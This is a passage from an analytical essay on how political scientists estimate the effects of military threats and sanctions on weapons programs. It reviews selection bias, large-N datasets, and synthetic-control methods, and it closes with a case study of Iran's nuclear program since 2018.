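The direction of the bias depends on which cases are missing. A study of existing weapons programs leaves out any programs that threats prevented, so it can understate the benefits of threats, while a study of negotiations leaves out any talks that threats prevented, so it can understate the harm. A single policy could prevent both, in which case a specialist on proliferation would wrongly see it as useless and a specialist on diplomacy would wrongly see it as helpful.

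### Remedies and what they assume

Some researchers acknowledge the bias and claim only that their results hold for crises. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, argues that limiting the claim this way does not solve the problem. In Fearon's example of alliances, for instance, allied defenders in the sample tend to face more determined opponents than other defenders do, so simply comparing the two groups gives the wrong answer even about crises.

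A more direct remedy is to collect cases in which nothing happened. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, propose following pairs of long-standing rivals through time and asking when one of them starts a militarised dispute. This gives many observations per pair, including the years without a dispute. For weapons programs, the equivalent is a dataset of every state that could have started one, with a row for each year whether or not it did.

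This works only if the list contains the right states. Researchers usually identify long-standing rivals by their repeated disputes, so a pair that deterrence kept peaceful from the beginning may be missing from the list. A list of states that had shown interest in nuclear weapons would also omit any that a threat had discouraged early. A list of every country has the opposite problem, because it includes many that would never have sought a bomb. If a standing threat covers them all, their inaction makes the threat look more effective than it is.

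The researcher must also decide how to treat quiet cases. Vance and Ritter argue in *Is Peace a Missing Value or a Zero?* that political scientists often treat them as missing data when a two-part model would suit their question better. This model estimates the chance that an event happens, estimates the outcome among the cases where it does, and combines the two. For the 60 pairs of rivals, the chance of an agreement is 30/60 × 15/30, or 25 per cent, without threats and 10/60 × 7/10, or about 12 per cent, with them. The model correctly counts a pair that never met as having reached no agreement, so it shows the harm from threats. But it doesn't remove confounders such as hostility between the rivals.

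Sample selection models, often called Heckman models, treat the outcomes of quiet cases as real but unobserved. One equation estimates which cases enter the record, and another estimates how the recorded cases turn out. The model also estimates how strongly the unmeasured influences in the two equations are related and corrects the results for that connection. For instance, a government that enters a crisis when its measured traits make that unlikely may have hidden reasons for doing so, and the same reasons may make it hold out longer.

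To do this reliably, the model must include at least one factor that affects whether a case enters the record but does not separately affect how it ends. Brandt and Schneider (2007), in *Selection Models and the Study of Politics*, argue that many applications lack such a factor because researchers put the same predictors in both equations. One is hard to find for crises because almost everything that discourages a challenge, such as an alliance or a nuclear arsenal, also affects whether a challenger later backs down. Without a suitable factor, the correction depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of unmeasured influences, and it can introduce more error than it removes.

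A dispute over treaties shows how much results can depend on that assumption. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that this commitment improved compliance. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a selection method to allow for unobserved reasons for accepting the commitment, and found that it had little effect of its own. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that von Stein's method makes strong assumptions about distributions and is statistically inconsistent, meaning that its estimates need not approach the right answer even with unlimited data. They matched governments that had accepted the commitment with similar ones that had not, and found an effect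 close to Simmons's original estimate.

They also pointed out that a treaty can attract willing governments and still hold them to their promises. But matching can balance only measured characteristics, and von Stein was concerned about unmeasured ones, so the matched result does not settle the question. The same doubt applies to arms control, where a government that accepts inspected limits after a threat may have given in to pressure or may have lost interest in the weapon before the threat.

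Another approach starts from the decisions themselves. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, argues that standard regression methods generally fail to capture situations in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, therefore use a simple game as their statistical model. An attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender then chooses whether to fight. If *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will fight, attacking is worth

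*p* × (value of war) + (1 − *p*) × (value of the defender giving way).

The attacker goes ahead if it expects attacking to be worth more than leaving things as they are. Signorino and Tarar estimate both sides' preferences together, so anything that makes the defender more likely to fight also factors into the attacker's decision.

They apply this to the 58 crises and find that the chance of war often rises and then falls as the military balance shifts towards the defender. A very weak defender gives way, a somewhat stronger one fights, and a much stronger one deters the attack. A standard regression would miss this because it assumes that a factor always moves the result in the same direction. Their model reproduces 93 per cent of the outcomes, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated 21 coefficients from only 58 crises.

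They also ran a harder test, leaving out two border crises between the Soviet Union and Japan and predicting their outcomes from the remaining cases. In 1937 Japan matched the Soviet forces at the border, and the Soviet troops withdrew. In 1938 Japan sent half as many troops as the Soviet Union, and the two sides fought. The model predicted both outcomes correctly.

However, their game begins after the challenger has made its threat and the defender has responded, so it leaves out the choice central to Fearon's argument. Signorino and Tarar acknowledge that selection may still affect their results. They find that attackers value war more highly when the threatened state has an alliance with the defender, and suspect that this reflects the selection effect Fearon described.

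Leaving out the challenger's first move also weakens their claim about the Berlin blockade of 1948, when the Soviet Union cut off land access to the Western-held part of the city. They estimate that the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin without nuclear weapons. This assumes the rest of the crisis would have been the same, but Stalin might have chosen a different moment or made larger demands against a non-nuclear opponent. To include the first move, researchers would need data on governments that considered a challenge but did not make one. They would also need many more than 58 cases, because adding a move to the game creates more possible outcomes.

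## What do the large statistical studies find?

Researchers have built datasets much larger than the set of 58 deterrence crises, covering threats to use force, threats of economic sanctions, and decisions to start or abandon nuclear weapons programs. Most studies that use them measure whether a target gave way or whether a government started a program. Neither outcome is an agreed limit on weapons, but both are relevant to whether threats could lead to one.

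### Threats to use force

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused. It excludes demands that the target could meet by doing nothing, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, issued before American troops had crossed, and warnings from governments that had seized land to the owner not to take it back. It also excludes threats between states already at war. It includes threats that historians now think were bluffs or pretexts for war, because the target could not have been sure of that at the time.

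Sechser counts a threat as a success if the target voluntarily complied with the main substance of the demand. He records partial compliance separately, and notes when the challenger simply took what it wanted. Iraq ignored the American ultimatum to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the threat counts as a failure, although a coalition then drove the Iraqi army out. The American threat against Iran over the embassy hostages in 1979 also counts as a failure, because it had lapsed by the time Iran released the hostages in 1981.

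By this standard 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41 per cent. Deterrent threats succeeded more often, in 59 per cent of the 58 crises and in 50 per cent of the great-power cases that Danilovic collected. The gap fits the common belief that deterring is easier than compelling, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

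Every episode in the collection contains a threat, so there are no cases without one for comparison, and the 41 per cent cannot show how much difference threats make. Sechser argues that a state is unlikely to threaten war for something its rival already meant to give up, and he knows of no such case among the 210. If he is right, few of the 87 targets that complied would have done so without any pressure. But a quiet request or an offer of something in return might have persuaded some of them.

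Comparing different threats is more informative. Threats succeeded half the time (81 of 162) when the challenger mobilised troops or staged a show of force, but only one time in eight (6 of 48) when it did neither. This fits the idea that threats work by revealing resolve. It doesn't show that these displays caused the higher success rate, because leaders probably mobilise over the demands they care about most.

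Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36 per cent of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Sechser argues that giving in to a powerful state endangers the target's reputation and may invite further demands. Selection could also explain the difference, because a weak state has little reason to threaten a strong one unless it expects to win.

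In *Standoffs* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann used the same collection to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They tightened the definition of success to require that the target meet every demand and the challenger use no force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and other challengers 32 per cent. After controlling for the balance of conventional forces, past conflict between the two states, the kind of issue at stake and any show of force, they estimated the probability of success at 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for others, a gap that could be due to chance.

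They argue that nuclear weapons can punish a state but are poor tools for seizing what it holds. A state that wants a disputed province gains nothing by irradiating it, and the diplomatic damage from a nuclear attack would far outweigh the value of most demands. The target knows this and discounts the threat.

The main objection is that nuclear states may pick harder fights, which would hide the advantage their weapons give them. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or the target's leadership, the issues governments resist most, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. Many of the failed threats also involved demands for small concessions, such as the release of the crew of the American ship *Pueblo*, which North Korea refused in 1968. A model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success produced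 the same result. These checks weaken the objection but cannot rule it out, because a label such as "policy" or "territory" is a crude guide to how much a government cares about an issue.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that nuclear states tend to win more of the international crises in a standard dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the observations in that dataset contain no coercive threat. It records the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington demanded nothing of Moscow and Moscow conceded nothing. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although the ultimatum failed and only the war succeeded. Sechser and Fuhrmann's coding is better for studying the effects of threats.

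### Threats of economic sanctions

Governments threaten sanctions far more often than they threaten war, so there are more cases to study. For a long time researchers counted only the sanctions that governments imposed. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that this leaves out the most successful cases, because sanctions hurt both sides and a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before they are imposed.

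Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) open *Success of economic sanctions threats* with an example from Drezner's earlier work. In 1991 the United States made support for $10 billion in housing loans conditional on Israel freezing settlement construction in the occupied territories. They count the threat as a success because Israel eventually conceded. But Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir resisted until he lost the election of June 1992, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to limit building. How the case is coded therefore depends on whether a change of government counts as an effect of the threat.

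The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions (TIES) data contain 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. About half concern trade disputes, and the United States took part in nearly half. Targets gave way in 27 per cent of cases on a strict definition, and in 40 per cent if negotiated settlements also count.

Walentek and colleagues used these data to test whether threats succeed because the sanctions would hurt the target, because the target knows the sender well enough to judge its resolve, or because a democratic sender would embarrass itself by backing down. They measured expected harm on a three-step scale based on news coverage at the time of the threat, familiarity by the number of alliance links connecting the two states, and potential embarrassment by how democratic the sender was.

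Only expected harm predicted which threats succeeded. Each step up the expected-harm scale multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9, which would raise a 30 per cent chance to just over 70 per cent. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two states were close or the sender was democratic, but neither factor predicted success among threats alone.

The estimate for expected harm comes from 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, so it leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions. If senders were more likely to carry out the more harmful threats, the sample is missing many harmful threats that failed, and the estimate is too high. Greater expected harm was still associated with more success in a model that added the imposed sanctions, for 556 cases in all.

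Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, followed 625 sanctions threats in the TIES dataset through each stage. The target gave way at least partly after 134 of them, or 21 per cent. The sender carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed, and 93 of those sanctions worked, or 33 per cent. Imposed sanctions therefore worked more often than threats. But 134 of the 227 successes, or 59 per cent, came before any sanctions began, which is consistent with Drezner's claim that researchers who ignore threats miss most of the successes.

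Morgan and Kobayashi asked whether sender and target governments were really bargaining. In the standard model, the sender doesn't know whether it faces a weak target that would yield to sanctions or a tough one that would not. A weak target sometimes holds out, hoping to pass for a tough one, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage this. The model predicts that threats will succeed more often when the sender cares more about the issue and when sanctions would hurt it less. Less obviously, it also predicts that a sender will impose sanctions less often when they would hurt the target badly, because a target that held out against such a threat is probably tough.

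The data gave these predictions almost no support. Threats were less successful on issues important to the sender, and senders were more likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target. Morgan and Kobayashi at first found that cheap sanctions make better threats, but this result lost statistical significance when they added other factors. They concluded that the bargaining model has the wrong mechanism, even though it correctly predicts that threats matter and that costly sanctions work better.

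They suspect that the error comes from how the model treats costs. Governments impose sanctions, but firms bear the costs, and firms find other customers and suppliers or ways around the law. A ban on $3 million of yearly trade may therefore cause a one-time adjustment cost instead of a $3 million loss every year. A target that believes a threat might still reasonably hold out to see how strictly the sender enforces the ban. Once its firms have adjusted, it has little left to gain by giving in.

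Their test of the sender's interest is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They treat an issue as important to the sender if it concerns the target's military actions, a territorial dispute or the supply of weapons to others, but all three also appear on their list of issues important to the target. Threats on these issues may fail because the target cares too much to yield, whatever it thinks of the sender's resolve. This matters for weapons programs, which are usually important to both sides.

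### Sanctions against nuclear programs

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller (2014) applied the argument about hidden successes to nuclear weapons. He studied a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of American sanctions meant to stop nuclear programs. He compared cases by how much a country depended on the United States and whether the threat of sanctions was credible. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states taking certain steps towards a bomb. If threats deter, these laws should have discouraged dependent countries from starting programs and made little difference to the others.

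Miller found that since the late 1970s only inward-looking regimes with few ties to the United States have pursued nuclear weapons. Sanctions on programs already under way usually failed, because they fell mostly on governments with little to lose. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, which extends the study, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases. South Korea and Taiwan fit his argument because both had started their programs before US laws made punishment likely.

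Four scholars reviewed Miller's book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, and Miller replied. All four reviewers praised it, but they questioned parts of its history of American policy and how much credit the sanctions deserve.

Matthew Fuhrmann argued that a statistical model that treats every year after 1976 as a period of credible sanctions may be picking up the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Miller had already included each country's ratification in his model, and both ratification and dependence on the United States reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb. He also argued that the treaty was not enough by itself, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started programs between 1970 and 1976. But he conceded that its effect is hard to isolate, because there are almost no American sanctions from before the treaty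 to compare with later ones.

Julia Macdonald pointed to the supplier controls of the mid-1970s, when exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Jayita Sarkar argued that these controls worked badly because European governments and firms kept selling, and that this counts against the claim that American policy was effective. Miller replied to both that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a program since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export controls that applied to everyone should not have stopped only the countries aligned with the United States. He added that European governments supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and that there is no clear case of their doing so since. His reply to Macdonald is persuasive, but his reply to Sarkar is less so, because the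 end of European sales may itself explain why new programs stopped.

Andrew Coe argued that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe and Jane Vaynman had proposed that the superpowers colluded to keep the bomb from everyone else, including their own friends. If Washington let its friends have it, they reasoned, Moscow would do the same, and both would lose influence. Miller replied that the timing counts against their account, because China's 1964 nuclear test changed American policy and France's earlier test did not. He left readers to compare the two works on the rest.

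That reply addresses why the United States adopted its policy, but not why the policy worked. South Korea, for example, had more reason to give up a bomb if it could count on Moscow not to supply one to North Korea. Some of the success that Miller credits to the threat of sanctions may therefore be due to an understanding between Washington and Moscow. If so, the threats helped to enforce an agreement that the two rivals had already reached, rather than producing one.

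Sarkar also listed cases in which Washington tolerated a nuclear program. The best known is Pakistan's, which both the Carter and Reagan administrations accepted because they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller accepted that enforcement was uneven but maintained that the United States threatened and punished other countries, including allies, far more often after 1964. Macdonald observed that Miller judges a threat's credibility largely by whether the target obeyed. A government may believe a threat and continue its program anyway, because it fears losing American protection whatever it does or thinks it can keep the work secret. Miller agreed that the book needed more evidence from inside the target governments.

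The countries that Miller thinks sanctions deterred depended on the United States for trade, aid or troops. A protector was threatening to withdraw its support, which differs greatly from one rival threatening another. An ally with American soldiers on its territory also has less need for its own bomb. The change after the late 1970s is some evidence that sanctions mattered as well, since many of these countries had protection before then. But we can learn little from the finding about how hostile states respond to threats, except that American sanctions alone seldom stopped them.

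### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities is the closest thing to a statistical record of force against weapons programs. The peacetime raids caused modest delays, and the wartime raids smaller ones. Using cases from 1941 to 2000, Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that governments were more likely to attack such facilities, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought the state seeking the bomb, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two states had opposed foreign policies.

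These conditions also make a negotiated limit less likely, so they would confound any comparison of attacked and unattacked programs. Each estimate of delay depends on a counterfactual as open to dispute as the one for Osirak, and there have been so few peacetime raids that revising the judgement about one of them changes the average.

### Few cases, counted in different ways

The success rates in these studies range from 14 to 41 per cent, and some of the spread comes from how the researchers count.

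| Researchers | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 threats of force | The target complied in full, in some cases after limited force | 41% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | The same threats, with each threatening state counted separately | The target complied in full and the challenger used no force | Just over 30% |
| Walentek and colleagues, from TIES | 1,412 sanctions cases | The target gave way | 27% |
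| Walentek and colleagues, from TIES | The same cases | The target gave way or negotiated a settlement | 40% |
| Morgan and Kobayashi | 625 threats of sanctions | The target gave way at least partly before sanctions began | 21% |
| Morgan and Kobayashi | 285 imposed sanctions | The target gave way at least partly afterwards | 33% |
| Miller | 22 cases of American sanctions on running nuclear programs | The sanctions stopped the program | 14% |

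Studies can code the same event differently. In 1968 the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, then invaded, and the reforms ended. Sechser's 2011 article lists this as a successful threat, while the 2017 chapter lists it as a failure because Moscow used force. Comparisons within a study are less sensitive to these coding choices than overall success rates are. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried two looser definitions of success and limited the sample to the years after 1945, and nuclear challengers still did no better than others. Morgan and Kobayashi's results also held under a looser definition.

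Coding cannot solve the shortage of cases. If Miller's 22 cases were independent draws from a larger population, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 3 to 35 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding about nuclear states depends on ten successes among about fifty threats, and those ten come from only seven crises. Britain, France and the United States, for example, each get a success for their joint 1994 demand that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy guns from Sarajevo. The results are much the same when only the leading state in each joint threat is counted, but the dataset still contains less evidence than its number of rows suggests.

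The studies also share cases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Iraq, for example, appears as a target of military threats, of sanctions and of bombing raids on its reactors. In the 1990s it faced all of these at once, along with intrusive inspections, so a regression cannot show which of them ended its nuclear program.

Few of the demands concerned limiting weapons. Among the seven crises in which a nuclear state's threat succeeded, three involved such demands: the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, a Soviet submarine base there in 1970, and the return of weapons inspectors to Iraq in 1997. None was a demand to sign a treaty. The Iraqi case is the closest to arms control, but the success didn't last. In 1998 the United States and Britain threatened Iraq over the inspectors again, and that threat is among the failures. A study limited to 1997 would count the first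 threat as having secured verification.

None of these studies uses an arms control agreement as its outcome, and a study that did would need a lot of data because agreements are rare. Suppose a pair of rivals has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing on limits in any year, and a threat cuts this to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 yearly observations of threatened pairs and as many of unthreatened ones. Following all 210 of Sechser's threats for five years each would supply only 1,050 of the first kind, and most of those threats had nothing to do with arms.

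The number of observations needed is even larger in practice, because consecutive years of a rivalry tend to be similar. A researcher could instead study the opening of talks, which happens more often. If the yearly chance of talks were 10 per cent and a threat halved it, about 430 years of observations in each group would be enough, but the result would be about talks rather than arms limits.

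## Can natural experiments and synthetic controls isolate the effect of a threat?

If researchers could assign threats by lottery, the threatened governments would on average be no more determined than the others, and confounders would not matter. Nobody can run that experiment, but sometimes an outside event determines who is threatened in a way that partly resembles a lottery. This is called a natural experiment. The American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes fairly close to one. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was within the limits when President Trump withdrew in May 2018, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA* explains. The withdrawal therefore owed more to the 2016 American election than to anything Iran had just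 done in its nuclear program, which removes a confounder that biases most comparisons. But researchers still have to estimate what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed.

### Designs that imitate an experiment

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a threatened country with the change over the same years in an unthreatened one. If a threatened country's military spending rises from 3 to 5 per cent of national income while an unthreatened neighbour's rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the estimated effect is (5 − 3) − (3 − 2), or one percentage point. The two countries can start at different levels, but the design assumes that without the threat both would have changed by the same amount. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, point out that the design suits policies affecting many households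 or firms better than policies aimed at a single country. The design also requires that shocks such as a slump in oil prices affect every economy equally.

An interrupted time series compares a country with its own past. The researcher fits a trend to the years before the threat, extends it, and measures how far later figures depart from it. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed at the same time. A cruder version compares figures from before and after, ignoring the trend. For example, *Iran Under Sanctions* reports that Iran's real income per head fell by about 14 per cent over 2018 and 2019, as American sanctions returned. Attributing the whole fall to the sanctions assumes that income would otherwise have stayed level.

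An event study looks at a much shorter period, often a few days around an announcement, and needs a measure that responds quickly, such as an exchange rate. It assumes that the announcement was a surprise and that no other important news arrived in those days. Laudati and Pesaran report that new sanctions on Iran, or even their announcement, have always led to a sharp fall in the rial. A fall after an announcement is unusually direct evidence about threats, because it happens before any sanction takes effect. But it shows only that currency traders believed the threat, not that Iran's leaders became readier to make concessions.

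### Synthetic control

Synthetic control builds the comparison out of several countries at once. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate what political conflict had cost the economy of Spain's Basque Country. The researcher chooses a pool of "donors", which are countries that never received the treatment, and gives each one a weight. The estimated effect in year *t* is

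*Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*Y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*Y*₂ₜ + … + *w*ₙ*Y*ₙₜ),

where *Y*ₜ is the treated country's outcome, *Y*₁ₜ is the first donor's outcome in the same year, and *w*₁ is the first donor's weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Within those rules, the researcher picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared gaps in the years before the treatment. If the weighted average followed the treated country closely for many years, the same underlying forces probably drive both, so the average is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the treatment.

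Suppose a rival threatens a country with sanctions at the start of year 4. The table gives the exports of that country and three donors, in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened country | 48 | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| Donor A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Donor B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Donor C | 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Synthetic country (0.6 × A + 0.4 × B) | 48 | 51 | 58 | 63 |

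Weights of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and zero for C reproduce the real country's exports exactly in the first three years. In year 4 the synthetic country exports $63 billion and the real one $54 billion, so the estimated effect of the threat is a loss of $9 billion, or 14 per cent. Comparing year 4 with year 3 would have shown a loss of only $4 billion, because that comparison leaves out the growth in exports that would have happened without the threat.

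A placebo test checks whether a gap of that size is unusual. The researcher treats each donor in turn as if it had been threatened, builds a synthetic version of it from the other donors, and measures the gap. Some donors can't be matched. Country A exports less than B and C in every year, so any weighted average of those two is too high. The closest one misses by $15–20 billion before the imaginary threat and by $20 billion after it. Researchers therefore divide each country's later gap by its typical earlier gap and check whether the threatened country has the largest ratio. With three donors, it would have the largest of the four ratios by chance one time in four, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. With nineteen donors, the minimum is 0.05.

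### What sanctions cost Iran's economy

Most of these studies examine the sanctions of 2012, when the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil and the SWIFT payments network disconnected Iranian banks. *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran* (Gharehgozli, 2017) built a synthetic Iran from thirteen countries and found that sanctions cut real GDP by more than 17 per cent between 2011 and 2014. *Who is afraid of sanctions?* (Ghomi, 2022) also used synthetic control and found that the loss peaked at 19.1 per cent after four years.

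Laudati and Pesaran doubt that the synthetic control method suits Iran. Iran has faced sanctions of varying severity since 1979, so there is no clean period before the treatment, and it is unclear which countries belong in the comparison pool. They instead measured the intensity of sanctions from daily coverage in six newspapers and related it to economic growth, controlling for oil prices and global economic conditions. Iran grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1989 and 2020, and they estimate that it could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent without sanctions. Losing even one percentage point of growth a year would leave an economy about a quarter smaller after three decades. However, their model leaves about 83 per cent of the variation in growth unexplained, and their estimate includes the effects of corruption and other distortions that sanctions encouraged.

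A newer study, *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk 2026), explains why the synthetic control estimates need care. Spruk built a synthetic Iran from a pool of nineteen developing countries that had kept normal relations with the West, weighting Mexico at 37 per cent, Nigeria at 25, Thailand at 24 and Kazakhstan at 13. Before 2012, its income per head typically differed from Iran's by about 1.4 per cent. By this comparison, sanctions reduced Iran's income per head by about 12 per cent in 2012–15, with a confidence interval from roughly 3 to 20 per cent. In the placebo test, Iran had the largest ratio of the twenty countries, the strongest result possible with nineteen donors.

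The standard method also shows a loss of about 8 per cent persisting until 2024, but Spruk finds this result unreliable. Oil income made up about 23 per cent of Iran's GDP before the sanctions, but only 7 per cent of the synthetic country's. The close match before 2012 did not reveal this difference, because oil prices and incomes in developing countries rose together in the 2000s. When the oil price more than halved after 2014, the real Iran suffered much more than the synthetic one. After Spruk adjusts for oil, the loss in 2016–17 almost disappears, and the later estimate becomes a gain, which he considers no more reliable than the original loss.

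The evidence is therefore good for a sharp loss in the first four years but weak for a lasting one. But these studies measure the harm sanctions did after governments imposed them. To test whether that harm, or the fear of more, made Iran more willing to accept limits, a study would have to measure a different outcome, the nuclear program itself.

### Iran's nuclear program since 2018

The deal allowed Iran to hold up to 202.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. Iran had 123.9 kilograms in May 2018, when the United States withdrew, and the IAEA (2018) reported 139.4 kilograms that August. Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step only in May 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Associated Press reported in Arab News that the stockpile grew from 1,020.9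 kilograms in February 2020 to 1,571.6 in May. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In June 2022 it had the agency's cameras and other monitoring equipment removed.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its obligation to account for its nuclear material. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine the plant on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, about eighty times as much as in May 2018. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent,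 which is close to weapons grade.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked again.

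In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The draft that American officials read to journalists required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and suspended some sanctions (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the IAEA expected to resume inspections (*UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By mid-November, however, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the agency did not know where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Talks had also stalled over the uranium stockpile (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026), which Iran refuses to send abroad.

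### Why Iran has no donors

Suppose a researcher used a synthetic control to estimate how the return of American pressure in 2018 affected Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran had none in 2018. The IAEA describes Iran as the only country without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced highly enriched uranium, so the obvious donor countries had none either. Every possible set of weights would fit the earlier years perfectly, because any average of zeros is zero. The synthetic Iran would still have none in 2025, so the researcher would attribute all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's stock to American pressure. That estimate would be no better than a before-and-after comparison.

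A synthetic control for Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium is no easier to build. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands enrich uranium, but mainly to fuel power stations, and none of them was under a deal like Iran's. Iran's own stockpile before 2018 was small because the deal capped it, so those years are little guide to what Iran would have done without a cap. Inspectors' access has the same problem, because no average of less closely inspected countries could match Iran's. In May 2018 the IAEA's director general called Iran's verification regime the most robust in the world, as USIP's *Timeline* records.

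Even with donors, the researcher would have to decide what the treatment was, because in 2018 the United States broke a promise, brought back sanctions and threatened worse, all within months. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security, Miller counts the withdrawal among several decisions that weakened American assurances, because Washington had punished a government that was complying. If he is right, Iran's stockpile may have grown more because of the lost assurance than because of the threat, and a threat made without breaking the deal might have had a different effect. The timing of Iran's first breaches does not settle the question. They came in May 2019, around the time Washington ended the waivers that had let some countries keep buying Iranian oil, so Iran may have been responding to the oil sanctions, or it may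 have waited a year to see whether the deal still had any value.

A shorter window does not separate the causes either. The board's censure, Iran's announcement of a new plant and the first bombs all came within two days in June 2025. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, but an event study could overstate that resolution's effect. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already declared the agreement void and had done nothing to implement it, so the resolution may have changed only the date of the formal notice.

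The bombing also ended the measurements. The IAEA's September 2026 report still put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, a figure dated 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A dataset that copied the latest figure into each quarter would show the stockpile levelling off on the day the attacks began, and an interrupted time series analysis would attribute that to the bombing. Iranian officials say the damage stopped enrichment, which may be true, but no inspector has been able to check.

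Iran offers one possible comparison group, the thirteen of its 22 declared nuclear facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the June 2025 attacks. A difference-in-differences study could test whether inspectors lost more access at the other nine. But the agency's latest quarterly report as of June 2026 listed visits only to the Bushehr power station, whose three units account for three of the thirteen, and inspectors had reached none of the other ten. Iran's suspension of cooperation covered the whole country, so the undamaged sites were effectively treated too. Comparing them with the damaged ones would miss most of the loss. The agency had also stopped its own work when the war began in February, so part of the lost access reflects danger to inspectors rather than Iranian refusal.

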